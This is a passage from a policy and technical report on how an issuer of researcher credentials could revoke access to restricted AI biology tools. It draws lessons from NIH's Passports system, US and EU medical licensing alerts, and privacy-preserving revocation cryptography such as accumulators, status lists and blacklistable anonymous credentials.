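Passports have limits, though. Under GA4GH's rules, a provider grants no new access after the expiry time but may wait until shortly afterwards to begin removing existing access, so a provider of dangerous tools would want a stricter rule. If a source doesn't record when it made a statement, the issuer may fill in the current time, provided the source is kept up to date. If the source is out of date, the visa will look more recent than the information behind it. And if Ben logs in through the university on 5 April, its system will accurately report what the records contain in a statement dated that day, so a limit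 on the statement's age won't catch records that are out of date.

### How NIH uses them

NIH controls access to many human genetic datasets through the dbGaP database. According to Internet2's *CIO Perspectives On Federated Cybersecurity* (2023), NIH's Researcher Auth Service (RAS) has been its central broker for identity and permissions since 2020. That year, NIH also registered with GA4GH its own type of visa, which combines several dataset approvals. The underlying dbGaP data include the user's role, the authority for the approval and the approval's expiry date.

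Data platforms are still adopting the system. Terra, a cloud service where researchers analyse NIH data, switched access to data from AnVIL, an NIH programme, to RAS and Passports in March 2026. Terra's *RAS Integration for AnVIL Data* (2026) calls the previous arrangement, which relied on files sent from dbGaP, "brittle, error-prone". On BioData Catalyst, another NIH platform, a new approval takes effect after about 48 hours. If withdrawals take as long, they would add about two days to any delay at the university.

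NIH checks a researcher's identity more strictly than whether their employment is current. Its controlled-access repositories require the highest REFEDS level of identity assurance, according to Internet2's *A Roadmap to Be NIH Ready*. That level shows that somebody checked Ben's identity carefully, which remains true after he leaves. Some researchers also reach NIH systems through Login.gov, the US government's public login service. Internet2 lists the data from Login.gov as a name, an email address and the result of the login, with no employer. So Ben could change jobs and still log in as before. NIH would have to learn of his move from the people who must report it, or wait for the yearly renewal.

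One of those people is the head of his laboratory. FaceBase, a repository of data on the development of the face, accepts requests for controlled data only from permanent employees at about the level of a professor, and explicitly excludes postdoctoral researchers. The professor is responsible for everyone named on the request. This puts the duty on someone who knows on 1 March that Ben has gone. But the professor may want Ben to finish a joint paper and be in no hurry to remove him.

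### What this means for the rival schemes

Ben's case weakens the argument for ever shorter credentials and ever faster warnings, because delay in the personnel office caused 40 of his 41 days of wrongful access. The latency budget allowed 14 days for noticing a departure, which was too optimistic for a university like Ben's.

Late records can still be better than none. Suppose a fifth of 10,000 researchers move each year. If their access depends on a daily check of university records and lasts 41 days after they leave, about 225 will wrongly have access at any moment. If it lasts 72 days, about 395 will. With yearly renewal alone, about 940 would. Short-lived credentials are therefore worth having if each renewal requires a university login, but it matters little whether they last an hour or a day.

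Fixed expiry dates work well when an issuer takes them from employment contracts. If Ben leaves because his contract ends on 1 March, and his affiliation visa expires that day, it doesn't matter if the personnel office records his departure late. This wouldn't catch resignations, but if half of those 2,000 movers left on a date known in advance, copying the date into their credentials would roughly halve the 225. An issuer could get most of the benefit by asking researchers when their contracts end as part of the application.

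Continuous vetting does not help here, and usage monitoring helps only if Ben's move shows up in his account activity, such as a login from a new country.

The easiest improvement may be to ask a second person, the head of the researcher's laboratory. Suppose the issuer sends each head a list of the laboratory's users on the first of every month and suspends anyone the head doesn't confirm within a day. The head would have to answer twelve short messages a year. If the head strikes Ben off the 1 April list, his last credential ends by 2 April, nine days sooner than in the 41-day case and 40 days sooner than in the 72-day case.

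### Scientists without a university

An independent scientist has no employer whose records could confirm her status. GA4GH Passports can represent her, since the standard reserves the name "no.organization" for people without an institution and gives "public.citizen-scientist" as a sample role. But a provider learns from this only that no institution vouches for her.

An independent scientist can prove who she is in other ways. According to FITBIR's *Researcher Auth Service (RAS)*, a notice from an NIH database on brain injury, people in the United States can log in through Login.gov or the company ID.me once they have passed a higher level of identity checks. CILogon also accepts accounts from Google, Microsoft, GitHub and ORCID, a registry that gives each researcher a permanent number, but as far as CILogon's operators know, none of these supports an assurance standard. None of these logins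 shows what she is working on. The issuer has to examine a contract or research plan, perhaps speak to a collaborator, and repeat the check more often than it would for someone whose employer can vouch for them. Renewing 1,000 independent scientists every six months would mean 2,000 renewals a year, fewer than a single DEA specialist handles.

Company scientists are easier to cover in principle. A large drug company has its own login system and reasons to cut off leavers quickly, such as protecting trade secrets. CILogon already lets paying organisations connect their login systems without joining a federation, and an AI company could offer the same. Small start-ups are harder because the founder may run the laboratory, the personnel records and the login system, and so be the only person confirming that she still works there. The issuer should mark such a confirmation as self-asserted and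 look for evidence from an investor, a laboratory landlord or an external biosafety committee.

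## Whether separate bodies act on each other's decisions

An accurate staff list and a prompt warning don't help if the company that receives the warning leaves Ana's account open. Suppose five companies give her access, and each acts on 90% of the revocation notices it receives, independently of the others. The chance that all five act on a given revocation is only 59% (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), so in 41% of cases Ana would keep access to at least one restricted tool.

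US medical licensing is the longest-running test of whether independent bodies follow each other's decisions. Each state licenses the doctors who practise there, so a doctor with patients in three states needs three licences. A medical board can revoke only the licence it issued, so the other boards have to hear about the decision and then decide how to respond.

### How one board hears about another

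The National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB) is a confidential federal database of disciplinary actions and malpractice payments. State boards and hospitals have had to report to it since 1990, according to Oshel and Steinbrook's *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023* (2024). Oshel is a former Data Bank official, and the two wrote the report for Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for stricter discipline.

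NPDB's *How to Submit a Report* says a board must report an action within 30 days. A hospital must report when it restricts a doctor's privileges (permission to treat patients there) for more than 30 days over competence or conduct. It must also report when a doctor gives up privileges during an investigation, or in return for the hospital not starting one. If a hospital substantially fails to report, the government publishes its name and the hospital loses legal immunity for its disciplinary reviews for three years, according to NPDB's *Report to the Data Banks*.

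The hospital also sends a copy to a state board, typically the one in its own state. Public Citizen's *State Medical Boards Fail to Discipline Doctors With Hospital Actions Against Them* points out that the hospital doesn't directly notify other boards that license the same doctor. Those boards have to look the doctor up. Federal law requires hospitals to query the Data Bank when they appoint a doctor and every two years afterwards, but boards "may" query it, in the NPDB's wording.

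A one-time query returns whatever the Data Bank holds that day. With *continuous query*, a board or hospital enrols a doctor for a year for $2.50, and the Data Bank emails it within 24 hours of receiving a new report. The Data Bank scheduled a merger of the two services for 4 December 2026, so that every query would start with a year's monitoring. But the Data Bank says users can still cancel the monitoring as soon as they have the first answer. A hospital that does the minimum could therefore take two years to learn that another state has revoked a doctor's licence.

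The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) runs a faster service. Since 2000 it has emailed boards within 24 to 48 hours when another state disciplines one of their doctors, according to Contemporary OB/GYN. Adams (2007) describes a family doctor whose licence Alabama's board revoked in 2005 for having sex with a patient and improperly prescribing her drugs. The service alerted Ohio, where he was also licensed, and Ohio's board investigated and revoked his licence too. Adams calls this prompt, but Ohio didn't reach its decision until 2006.

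Some states also rely on doctors to report themselves. Florida gives them 30 days to tell its board about discipline elsewhere, according to the Florida Board of Medicine's *I have been disciplined by a medical board in another state*. A doctor who needs the Florida licence because he has lost another one has a reason not to report the loss.

### Automatic action under the Compact

The Interstate Medical Licensure Compact, an agreement that lets doctors get licences in several states more quickly, removes some of this discretion. Each doctor has a *state of principal license*, in effect a home state, whose decisions count for more than those of other member states. The table is based on the disciplinary section of the New Hampshire General Court's *Interstate Medical Licensure Compact* (2016).

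| Event | Effect on the doctor's licences in other member states |
|---|---|
| The home state revokes or suspends the licence, or the doctor surrenders it or gives it up to avoid discipline | They automatically take the same status |
| Another member state does so, or the doctor gives up that state's licence in the same way | Automatic suspension for 90 days while each board investigates; a board may end its own suspension sooner |
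| A member state imposes a lesser penalty, such as a fine | No automatic effect, but other boards may treat the offence as grounds for discipline |
| The home state reinstates the licence | Each licence stays restricted until the board that issued it acts |

If the Alabama doctor had held both licences through the Compact, with Alabama as his home state, he would have lost the Ohio one at once. The rule also covers doctors who give up a licence in place of discipline, so settling with one board doesn't protect their other licences.

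When a state other than the home state disciplines a doctor, the remaining boards can accept its findings of fact and law as conclusive and impose the same penalty or a lighter one. They can also open their own cases, and may have good reason to, because states use different standards of proof. Oshel and Steinbrook note that New Hampshire's legislature voted in 2024 to raise its standard from "preponderance of the evidence" (more likely than not) to "clear and convincing" evidence. A board with the higher standard might hesitate to punish a doctor based on findings that only met the lower one.

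### Doctors who kept a clean licence

In 2018 the *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel* and MedPage Today found at least 500 doctors who had faced public action by one state's board between 2011 and 2017 but had a clean licence in another state, according to Fierce Healthcare. The two outlets used records that a company called TruthMD gathers from thousands of sources.

That number is a minimum. It doesn't show what share of disciplined doctors escaped action elsewhere, since many of them hold only one licence. Some boards may also have examined a case and decided to do nothing, which would look the same in public records as not knowing about it. But the investigation suggests many boards weren't checking for discipline elsewhere. Public Citizen cites its finding that only 12 boards used continuous query, mostly for a few doctors each, and adds that 13 boards had not checked the Data Bank even once.

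Boards often fail to act on reports from hospitals too. By the end of March 2024, hospitals and similar bodies had reported 17,054 doctors to the Data Bank for restrictions of more than 30 days. Oshel and Steinbrook calculate that 51.8% of these doctors had ever faced any action by a state board, even a reprimand. Of the 933 whom hospitals had judged an immediate threat to health or safety, 54.1% had faced board action and about 430 had not.

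These percentages may make the boards look more responsive than they are, because a doctor counts as disciplined if a board acted at any time and for any reason. But a hospital can have grounds to stop a surgeon from operating that don't justify taking away her licence. That reason for not acting is much less convincing for the 430. Public Citizen's *Texas Medical Board Failing to Discipline Dangerous Doctors* (2012) reports an earlier analysis of 21 years of data, which found an even lower rate of action in Texas. The board there had never disciplined 58% of the doctors whom hospitals and other institutions had sanctioned.

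### Late reports and quiet resignations

Oshel and Steinbrook compared editions of their ranking and found that some boards were reporting late. Each edition uses a copy of the Data Bank from 31 March, which should include every action from the previous year, because even one taken on 31 December must be reported by 30 January. But the later copy contained actions that were missing from the earlier one, so those reports were at least two months late. This comparison doesn't reveal reports that a board never files.

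Pennsylvania's main medical board may be an example. It licenses almost 56,000 doctors, yet it reported 30 serious actions for 2021, 13 for 2022 and none for 2023. A board in another state that looked up a Pennsylvania doctor couldn't tell whether Pennsylvania's board had become lenient or had stopped sending reports.

Hospitals can avoid a report to the Data Bank by arranging for a doctor to resign just before an investigation begins or just after it closes, and Oshel and Steinbrook say that some do. The rules do require a report if the hospital agreed not to investigate in exchange for the resignation, but an outsider would have to prove the bargain. These deals are hard to count because they are meant to leave no record. Oshel and Steinbrook want the Data Bank to have the power to audit hospitals' reporting and to penalise managers who hide cases.

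### Signs of improvement

Boards took 1,073 actions in 2006 against doctors whom another state had disciplined, up 37% from 786 in 2003. FSMB's alerts may explain part of the rise, but so could more discipline in general or more doctors with several licences. The executive director of North Carolina's board told Contemporary OB/GYN that the alerts had "virtually stopped" disciplined doctors from escaping by moving, but the 500 doctors found later show that he was too optimistic.

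FSMB can only send alerts about actions that boards report to it. *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?* finds that most boards use FSMB's database, but some more often than others, and recommends that they report consistently.

More boards now use the Data Bank. Data that Oshel and Steinbrook obtained for 2022 or 2023 (their text and footnote disagree on the year) show that 26 of the 64 boards had enrolled ten or more doctors in continuous query, six had enrolled fewer than ten, and 32 had enrolled none. A few years earlier, only 12 boards had used the service at all. The number of boards that made no queries of either kind fell from 13 to seven.

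It is harder to show that this led to more discipline. Serious actions fell from 0.92 per 1,000 licensed doctors a year in 2019–2021 to 0.81 in 2021–2023, though the pandemic and late reports could explain some of the fall. Oshel and Steinbrook's own table contradicts their claim that nearly all the boards that enrolled most of their doctors were among the twenty highest-ranked for discipline. Massachusetts ranks 38th, Florida's osteopathic board ranks 28th, and three of the other boards are unranked because they license too few doctors.

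Texas has gone further than most states. The television station KXAN found 49 doctors who could practise there despite discipline elsewhere, according to D Magazine. AHCJ's *‘Dr. Death’ reform law shows the importance of investigating state licensing boards* (2023) describes a law, passed later that made the Texas board use continuous query and barred doctors whose licence another state had revoked. The Texas Medical Board's *TMB Bulletin* (2025) reports that the legislature has since extended the queries to every type of licence the board issues. Nobody appears to have published results for this law, or figures on how often and how quickly the Compact's automatic suspensions take effect.

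### Europe's three-day alerts

European countries recognise many of each other's professional qualifications, so a nurse barred in one country might look for work in another. The European Union's *Directive 2013/55/EU* (2013) created an alert mechanism to prevent this. When an authority or court restricts or bans a doctor, nurse or member of certain other professions, even temporarily, the country must alert all other member states within three days of the decision.

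The professional has more protection than under the US system. The authority must tell her about the alert in writing when sending it. She can appeal against the alert or ask for a correction, and the alert must then show that she is challenging it. She can also seek compensation if it was false. Authorities must delete an alert within three days of the restriction ending. The NPDB also notifies doctors and lets them dispute reports, but it keeps reports permanently unless someone corrects or voids them.

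The alerts go out quickly, but many concern nothing dangerous. The European Commission counted 38,206 alerts between 2020 and 2024, or about 21 a day. Countries labelled only 43% of them as based on "substantial reasons" connected with practising the profession. The rest had other causes, such as unpaid fees or an unrenewed licence. For vets and veterinary nurses, the share with substantial reasons was only 4%. Since 2021 Italy has sent about half of all alerts, while several countries sent ten or fewer in five years.

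Countries don't have to consult the alerts before they recognise someone's qualifications. The European Court of Auditors, which examines EU programmes, suggested that authorities in several countries skipped the check because there were so many alerts. It recommended making the check compulsory. Some authorities compare every new alert with their own registers, but others have no legal way to open a case over something a professional did abroad. The Commission replied that it could improve the information in the alerts, but that each country decides what legal effect an alert has.

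| System | Deadline for reporting | Duty to check | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPDB | 30 days for boards | Hospitals, every two years | None |
| FSMB alerts | Boards vary in how often they report | None; the alert arrives by email | None |
| Compact | None needed for the automatic effect | None needed for the automatic effect | Automatic for revocation, suspension and surrender |
| Texas since 2023 | 30 days for other states' boards | The state board, continuously | A revocation elsewhere bars the doctor |
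| EU alerts | 3 days | None under EU law | National law decides |

The US and European records show that a duty to report isn't enough, and that a shorter deadline doesn't help if recipients never look at the reports. They show less about what does work, because the Compact and Texas, which have the strongest rules, have no published results.

### What AI providers would have to agree

A contract between the issuer and the AI companies could oblige each company to report when it suspends or closes an account for safety reasons. The Data Bank's 30-day deadline would be far too long for a stolen account, and even Europe's three-day deadline would be slow. The duty should cover suspensions of any length, as well as customers who leave while staff are looking into their conduct. Otherwise a company could avoid a report by letting Ana cancel her subscription. The issuer could audit a sample of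 closed accounts to find any that a company failed to report.

The duty to check is easier to enforce for AI than for medicine. If software has to confirm Ana's status before it opens a restricted tool, no employee can forget to look her up. The issuer's server would also record which companies have stopped fetching the status list. The issuer could publish that record monthly, so customers and regulators wouldn't have to wait for journalists to discover the lapses.

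The Compact's distinction between the home state and other states is a good guide to which decisions should take effect automatically. The issuer is like the home board because it vetted Ana, so when it revokes her status, every company should end the access that relied on it. A company that catches her misusing its tool is more like a board in another state. Its decision could trigger a short suspension at other companies while they examine the evidence. A ninety-day suspension would be too long for a scientist in the middle of an experiment, but ten working days might be enough.

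All of this depends on the common identifier that lets a company match a notice to an account. Boards that use continuous query similarly supply each doctor's details in advance. But a common identifier also makes it easier to track Ana from one company to the next.

Companies also need to mean the same thing by the same sanction. In Michigan Medicine's *For Doctors Behaving Badly, Punishments Vary by State*, Byhoff, one of the researchers on a study of state boards, says that a doctor can lose their licence in one state for a violation that brings a fine in another. The word "surrendered" is also ambiguous. In FSMB's *About Physician Discipline* it means that a doctor gave up a licence voluntarily, "sometimes" during an investigation, so it could describe a doctor who was retiring or one who was trying to escape discipline. An AI company might likewise write "terminated" when a customer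 has stopped paying. Standard reason codes would help, but the companies should also keep billing disputes and lapsed subscriptions out of the system. Staff who receive hundreds of harmless notices will probably start to ignore them, as some European authorities seem to have done.

### Contracts instead of legal powers

Medical boards have powers that AI companies lack. Practising medicine without a licence is illegal, and a board can investigate a doctor, hold a hearing and publish findings that other boards can rely on. An AI company may close a researcher's account because an automated system flagged their requests, without a hearing or any finding that another company could assess. Other companies therefore have less reason to treat the closure as conclusive, which is another argument for a short suspension over permanent exclusion.

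Reporting is also legally riskier for an AI company than for a hospital. US law protects hospitals that discipline doctors through proper reviews, and they can lose that protection if they don't report. An AI company that wrongly tells its competitors that Ana is dangerous has no comparable immunity, and she might sue. Competitors that agree to refuse the same customer could also face questions under competition law. The risk should be smaller if companies report to an independent issuer and Ana consents to this when she applies.

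A European regulator may lack the legal power to act on misconduct in another country, but an AI company can write that power into its contracts. OpenAI's biology terms already let it suspend access at its sole discretion, so it could act on another company's warning without a new law, though it would need an incentive to do so when the warning concerns a paying customer.

The issuer can supply that reason by barring companies that repeatedly ignore revocations from accepting its credentials. Those companies would then have to vet every scientist themselves. The threat works only on companies that value the shared vetting. Ana could still turn to a company that never joined the scheme, whereas a doctor who loses every US licence can't lawfully practise anywhere in the country.

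## Whether a credential can be revoked without tracking its holder

If the issuer gives Ana the same number at every company, each company can match a revocation notice to her account. But any two companies can also compare records and see that the person asking one company's model about viral shells is designing proteins with the other's.

The issuer can avoid much of this without advanced cryptography. It can give Ana a different number at each company, say A17 at the language-model company and K52 at the protein-design company, and keep the table that connects them. When it revokes her status, it tells the first company to close A17 and the second to close K52. Many university login systems can already issue such identifiers. The companies can't use the numbers to link her accounts, although they might still link them through her email address or payment card.

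But the issuer then holds a list of every restricted tool Ana uses. If the issuer is her employer or a government-funded body, she may not want it to have that list. Keeping the list from the issuer is harder.

### What a credential gives away

*Selective disclosure* lets Ana show some of the facts in a credential and withhold the rest. She could prove she is a vetted virologist without giving her name or date of birth. *Unlinkability* means nobody can tell whether two presentations came from the same credential. Selective disclosure doesn't guarantee unlinkability. Flamini, Lehmann and Zacharakis (2026), in *Anonymous Credentials for the EUDI Wallet*, point out that an ordinary digital signature is itself a unique identifier. If Ana shows two companies the same signed credential, they can match the signatures even if she hides everything else.

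In *batch issuance*, the issuer gives Ana perhaps fifty copies of the credential, each with a different signature, and her software uses each copy once. Two companies that compare the copies they received find no matching signatures. But the issuer made all fifty, so it can recognise any copy that a company shows it.

*Anonymous credentials* remove this weakness. Ana's software sends a *zero-knowledge proof* instead of the signature. The proof shows that she holds a valid signature and reveals nothing more. Every proof looks different, even to the issuer. Cryptographers have had practical designs for about 25 years. Flamini and colleagues roughly estimate that the simplest kind takes 10 milliseconds and produces a 1 KB proof. If issuers and phones keep the type of signature they use now, a proof takes about 400 milliseconds and is about 300 KB.

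The facts that Ana chooses to show can still identify her. If 10,000 vetted researchers work at 500 institutions, each institution has 20 on average, and only one of them may be a virologist. A proof also normally reveals who issued the credential, which identifies her employer if her university issued it. Flamini and colleagues describe ways to hide which of several accepted issuers signed, using less than 5 KB of data for 64 issuers.

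Revocation can undo all this protection against tracking, because the company needs a way to recognize a revoked credential.

### Status lists and the size of the crowd

With a status list, Ana proves nothing about revocation and updates nothing. She only shows each company her position in the list.

*CRSet* (2025) notes that when a company downloads the list, the issuer learns that the company is checking somebody. The issuer doesn't learn whom. The list may have far more positions than people, but if the issuer has vetted only 10,000 people, Ana is hidden among 10,000 at most. That group shrinks if the download happens at three in the morning and the issuer knows that only a few of them work then. An AI company can solve this by downloading the list on a fixed schedule, so that the time of a download doesn't depend on when anyone logs in.

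The crowd doesn't protect Ana from the companies, because position 40,312 belongs to her alone. Two companies that both see it know they have the same customer. A company can also keep checking the position after she stops using its product. If the bit changes a year later, the company learns that something went wrong with her status.

Batch issuance helps here too. If each of 10,000 researchers has fifty credentials with separate positions, the list needs 500,000 bits, or about 63 KB before compression. To revoke Ana's credentials, the issuer changes fifty bits. But a company that compares the old list with the new one can see which fifty changed together and connect her earlier visits.

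In *ShadowPath*, Herbke, Rieder and colleagues (2026) have the holder do the lookup instead. Ana's software downloads the issuer's whole revocation record, finds her position and proves in zero knowledge that she isn't marked as revoked there. The company checks the proof against a short value that summarises the record, and never learns her position. In 30 trials on a desktop computer, the median proof took 0.37 seconds when the record was built as a tree of fifty simple steps, and 2.11 seconds when it was built as a tree of five complicated steps. On two mobile devices, a proof with the five-step tree took about 3 seconds. Checking a proof took less than 8 milliseconds in either case.

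Their design allows an issuer up to a million credentials, far more than a biology programme needs. A delay of three seconds once a day would hardly bother a scientist. However, the faster version only tested the proof, and the slower one was a more complete prototype. Neither version protects Ana if the issuer and the company work together.

### Accumulators

An *accumulator* packs a whole set of numbers into one short value. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya showed in 2002 how to use one to revoke anonymous credentials. The issuer puts a secret prime number *x* into Ana's credential and gives her a *witness*, *w*, which shows that *x* is in the set of valid numbers. If *a* is the accumulator's current value, then

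*w*^*x* = *a* (mod *n*),

where *n* is the product of two large primes that only the issuer knows, and "mod *n*" means that everyone keeps only the remainder after dividing by *n*. Ana proves in zero knowledge that she knows a *w* and an *x* that satisfy the equation, and that the same *x* is in her signed credential. The company learns that she is still in the set and nothing else.

Suppose the set contains 3, 5 and 7, and Ana has 5 and Ben has 7. The issuer starts from a public number *g* and publishes *a* = *g*^(3 × 5 × 7) = *g*^105. Ana's witness is *g*^21, because raising it to the power 5 gives *g*^105. When Ben leaves, the issuer removes 7 from the set and publishes *g*^15, so Ana's old witness no longer matches the published value.

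To repair it, she uses an update rule found in *privacy friendly revocation*, a set of lecture slides. She looks for whole numbers *b* and *c* such that 5*b* + 7*c* = 1, and finds *b* = 3 and *c* = −2. Her new witness is the old one to the power *c* times the new accumulator to the power *b*:

(*g*^21)^(−2) × (*g*^15)^3 = *g*^3.

Raising this to the power 5 gives *g*^15, as it should. Ben would need 7*b* + 7*c* = 1, which has no solution in whole numbers, so he can't repair his. Real systems use much larger primes, and only the issuer can remove a number from the set.

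Each revocation therefore makes work for everyone who still has a valid credential. *Scalable and Privacy-Preserving Revocation of Verifiable Credentials* (Colombo, 2024), a master's thesis on the planned Swiss electronic ID, measured this work for a newer type of accumulator based on elliptic curves. If the issuer revokes 2% of 10 million credentials a year, someone who has been offline for a month must catch up on about 16,500 revocations. This took under 0.4 seconds on a laptop, compared with 1.4 seconds for earlier methods. At about 80 bytes per revocation, the download is 1.3 MB.

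For 10,000 researchers and 100 revocations a year, the same method would require 8 KB of downloads a year. Colombo's software handled 256 revocations in 13 milliseconds, so the computing time would be too short to notice.

The timing of updates can also reveal when a holder works. If Ana's software asks for a new witness only when she wants to log in, the issuer can guess her working hours. Colombo suggests that everyone collect a new 48-byte witness at fixed intervals, such as once a week, and use the individual updates only for revocations since then. He also tested a method that splits each request between two servers, so that neither can tell on its own which witness the holder wants. For about 8 million credentials, this took the holder roughly a millisecond and less than 1 KB of data, but it doesn't protect the holder's privacy if the servers' operators collude.

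### Making the company do the work

A *group signature* shows that a member of a group signed a message, but not which member. With *verifier-local revocation*, the issuer publishes a *revocation token* for each member it removes. The company, as verifier, checks every new signature against every token and rejects any match. Ana's software never has to update anything, which suits a laboratory script that goes months without changes.

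The verifier's work grows with the number of tokens. If one test takes 2 milliseconds, checking a login takes 0.2 seconds with 100 revoked researchers and almost seven minutes with the 200,000 people whom Colombo's national scheme would revoke in a year. A method that suits a small profession would therefore be too slow for a country, unless the verifier had a shortcut.

In the basic design, once the issuer publishes Ana's token, a company can also test the old signatures it has kept and pick out everything she did. After a theft, that might help investigators find the thief's requests, but it seems unfair to someone who only changed jobs. Later designs use a different token for each period so that earlier signatures stay unlinkable. In the basic design, the issuer also holds everyone's tokens, so it could identify who made any signature that a company showed it.

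### Short validity and reissue

The simplest private method combines the one-day credential described earlier with batch issuance. Each morning, Ana's software collects a batch of single-use credentials, none of which contains a list position that could identify her.

If each researcher needed twenty credentials a day, 10,000 researchers would need 200,000 signatures a day, which one ordinary server could easily produce. If Ana's software collects her credentials automatically at a set time, the issuer learns that the software is switched on but little about her work. It would learn more if it made each credential on demand. BMI's *status management*, part of the German plan for a digital wallet, notes that credentials made fresh for every transaction need no revocation but require the issuer to take part in every transaction.

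The remaining weakness is collusion, because the issuer can recognise the signatures it made. The issuer can remove this weakness by issuing one short-lived anonymous credential a day instead of a batch. In a presentation on the Dutch wallet, Ringers quotes the observation that short lifetimes also work for anonymous credentials.

### The European wallet

The European Digital Identity Wallet, an app that holds official credentials, will be the largest test of these ideas. EU countries must offer a wallet by the end of 2026, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #3/2025* (2025).

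*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2977* (2024) sets the legal rules on revocation. Only the issuer of a credential may revoke it. Revocation of the core identity data in the wallet is permanent, and the issuer must tell the user within 24 hours and explain why. It must also publish the status of that data "in a privacy preserving manner". Where a service doesn't need to know who the user is, issuers must support techniques that ensure unlinkability.

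The wallet's technical framework also sets a 24-hour limit. Versions from 2025 let issuers either use *attestations* (the wallet's term for credentials) that last 24 hours or less, which they never have to revoke, or publish one of two kinds of list. EU Digital Identity Wallet's *ANNEX 1* defines these as a list of revoked or suspended credentials and a list giving the status of all valid ones. *Who Assures the Verifier?* (Sokolov, 2026) cites release 3.0.0 of the framework, so some details may have changed since.

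Cryptographers have criticised the design since 2024, when a group of prominent ones signed an open letter. As Colombo summarises it, their main complaint was that both the issuer and the services people visit could link their credentials. In their June 2026 talk, Flamini and colleagues still objected that batch issuance is costly and does nothing against collusion. They quote the EU's own law, which requires unlinkability. (The original text said "unlikeability", until a correction in April 2025.)

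They also explain why officials have held back. The wallet's core identity data may use only cryptography from an approved list, which doesn't include zero-knowledge proofs, and phones' security chips don't support them. Opening a bank account requires full identification anyway. Ringers accepts the criticism as valid but thinks its impact is limited, because single-use credentials already provide a fair amount of privacy. The cryptographers' first detailed reply on hardware, *Follow-up to Cryptographers’ Feedback on the EUDI ARF* (2024), did not cover revocation.

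The specifications have since moved towards the critics' position. *Comparing Privacy-Preserving Revocation for the EUDI Wallet* (Flamini, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that they now include anonymous credentials and single out four constructions for private revocation. Some are accumulators and the others use *signed pairs*, where the issuer usually sorts the revoked numbers and signs each pair of neighbours. If it has revoked 17 and 52 and nothing between them, someone with number 40 can prove that her number lies between a signed pair without revealing which pair. The researchers measured all four constructions on servers and a smartphone, using figures from a working national ID scheme, and found that none was best in every respect.

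The software is behind the specifications. *Clear Human Web* (2026) reports that the reference wallet's core library offers zero-knowledge proofs as an option, but that the reference app doesn't switch them on. An AI company would also have to register and get a certificate before it could request any data from a wallet.

### Banning someone whose name the company doesn't know

In all the methods so far, the issuer revokes the credential, and it knows Ana because it vetted her. A company that catches an anonymous user asking for help with a weapon wants to keep that person out, but it has no name to give the issuer.

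*SoK* (2024), a survey of digital identity systems, points out that banning users is easy if they have a fixed identifier. A *provider-specific pseudonym* keeps some of that convenience. Ana's credential contains a secret number, *x*. Her software turns the company's name into another number, *h*, and sends *P* = *h*^*x*, with a proof that *x* is the number in her credential. She has the same *P* on every visit to that company and a different one everywhere else, and nobody can work back from *P* to *x*. The company can follow her conduct over time and block *P* if she misuses the tool. But the protein-design company knows her by another pseudonym, so the ban doesn't apply there.

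*Blacklistable anonymous credentials* hide more, yet allow broader bans. On each visit, Ana's software picks a fresh *h* and leaves a *ticket*, the pair (*h*, *h*^*x*). If the company later objects to what happened on that visit, it adds the ticket to a ban list. At every login, users must prove in zero knowledge that no ticket on the list came from their own *x*. Ana can't produce this proof if one of the tickets is hers. The company never learns her name or which other visits were hers.

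A second company can copy the ticket to its own list, and Ana will then fail its test as well. The companies can therefore share a ban without sharing an identifier for her, as long as both accept credentials built on the same secret. But the second company gets no evidence with the ticket, so it has to trust the first one's judgement. With 1,000 tickets on the list, each login also requires 1,000 small proofs. A later design called PEREA avoids this by having users prove only that no ticket from their recent visits is on the list, so a company has to ban someone before they have logged in too many more times.

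Ana could escape a ban by telling the issuer she had lost her phone and asking for a new credential with a new secret. The issuer can't tell that she is the person on the list. It could make replacements slow and rare, or it could store a protected copy of each secret, which would reduce privacy somewhat.

A service that can't ban one anonymous user may block all of them. Many websites block visitors from Tor, a network that hides people's internet addresses, for this reason. *Fair anonymity for the Tor network* (2014) proposes that Tor users provide group signatures when they connect, so that the network can exclude those who misbehave and websites have less reason to block the rest. The European wallet's design provides for pseudonyms that limit how often someone can use a service, but according to *Clear Human Web*, no released wallet includes them.

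### How the methods compare

In this table, "offline" means that a company can check a credential while the issuer is unreachable.

| Method | When access ends | What can still link Ana's visits | Offline use | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status list | When the company next fetches the list | Her position, at every company that sees it | Until the list's end date | Published W3C standard; IETF version nearly final |
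| Accumulator | When the company adopts the new value | Nothing in the proof; the timing of updates might | Until the company requires a newer value | In the wallet's specifications; tested in prototypes |
| Verifier-local revocation | When the company receives the token | In basic designs, her token, once published | Yes, with the tokens it already has | Long known; rare in identity credentials |
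| Short-lived, single-use credentials | When the current batch expires | Signatures, if issuer and company collude | Until the batch expires | Works with ordinary signatures |
| Provider-specific pseudonym | At once, at one company | The pseudonym, within that company | Yes | Simple forms in use; anonymous forms mostly on paper |
| Blacklistable credentials | At the next login, wherever the ticket is listed | Nothing in the proof | Yes, for the company's own list | Research designs |

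None of the private methods has to be slower than an ordinary status list. The obstacle is that few products include them. Moro (2026) describes adoption of anonymous credentials as persistently poor and finds limited intent to use them even in the European wallet.

An AI programme doesn't need the strongest form of privacy, because each company already keeps Ana's conversations in an account. Giving her a different pseudonym at each company and a credential that expires after a day would keep each company from learning which others she uses, let the issuer cut her off within a day, and require little new software. If the one-day credential were also anonymous, the issuer couldn't find out which tools she used.

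### When the company needs a name

AEPD's *Response to ARF Discussion topics*, from Spain's data protection authority, recommends that designers separate the uses of a wallet in which people must identify themselves from those in which they must not. Restricted biology doesn't fit neatly into either category. Most of the time, a company needs to know only that somebody competent has vetted Ana. But if her requests start to look like work on a weapon, the company needs to ask her head of laboratory about her, which it can't do if it knows her only by a pseudonym.

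*Escrowed identity* is the usual compromise. Ana encrypts her name for each company and includes a proof that it matches the name in her credential. Only a third party, often called the judge, holds the key. If the company has good evidence of misuse, it takes that evidence to the judge, who can decrypt the name. Cryptographers discussed such arrangements long before digital wallets, after von Solms and Naccache warned that perfectly anonymous payments could allow crimes nobody could punish.

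*Auditable Credential Anonymity Revocation Based on Privacy-Preserving Smart Contracts* (2019) objects that the issuer and the judge could secretly conspire to identify people, and that everything depends on one judge. It proposes replacing the judge with a program on a shared ledger, which would make each use visible. But a program can't assess whether a request about viral stability was sinister.

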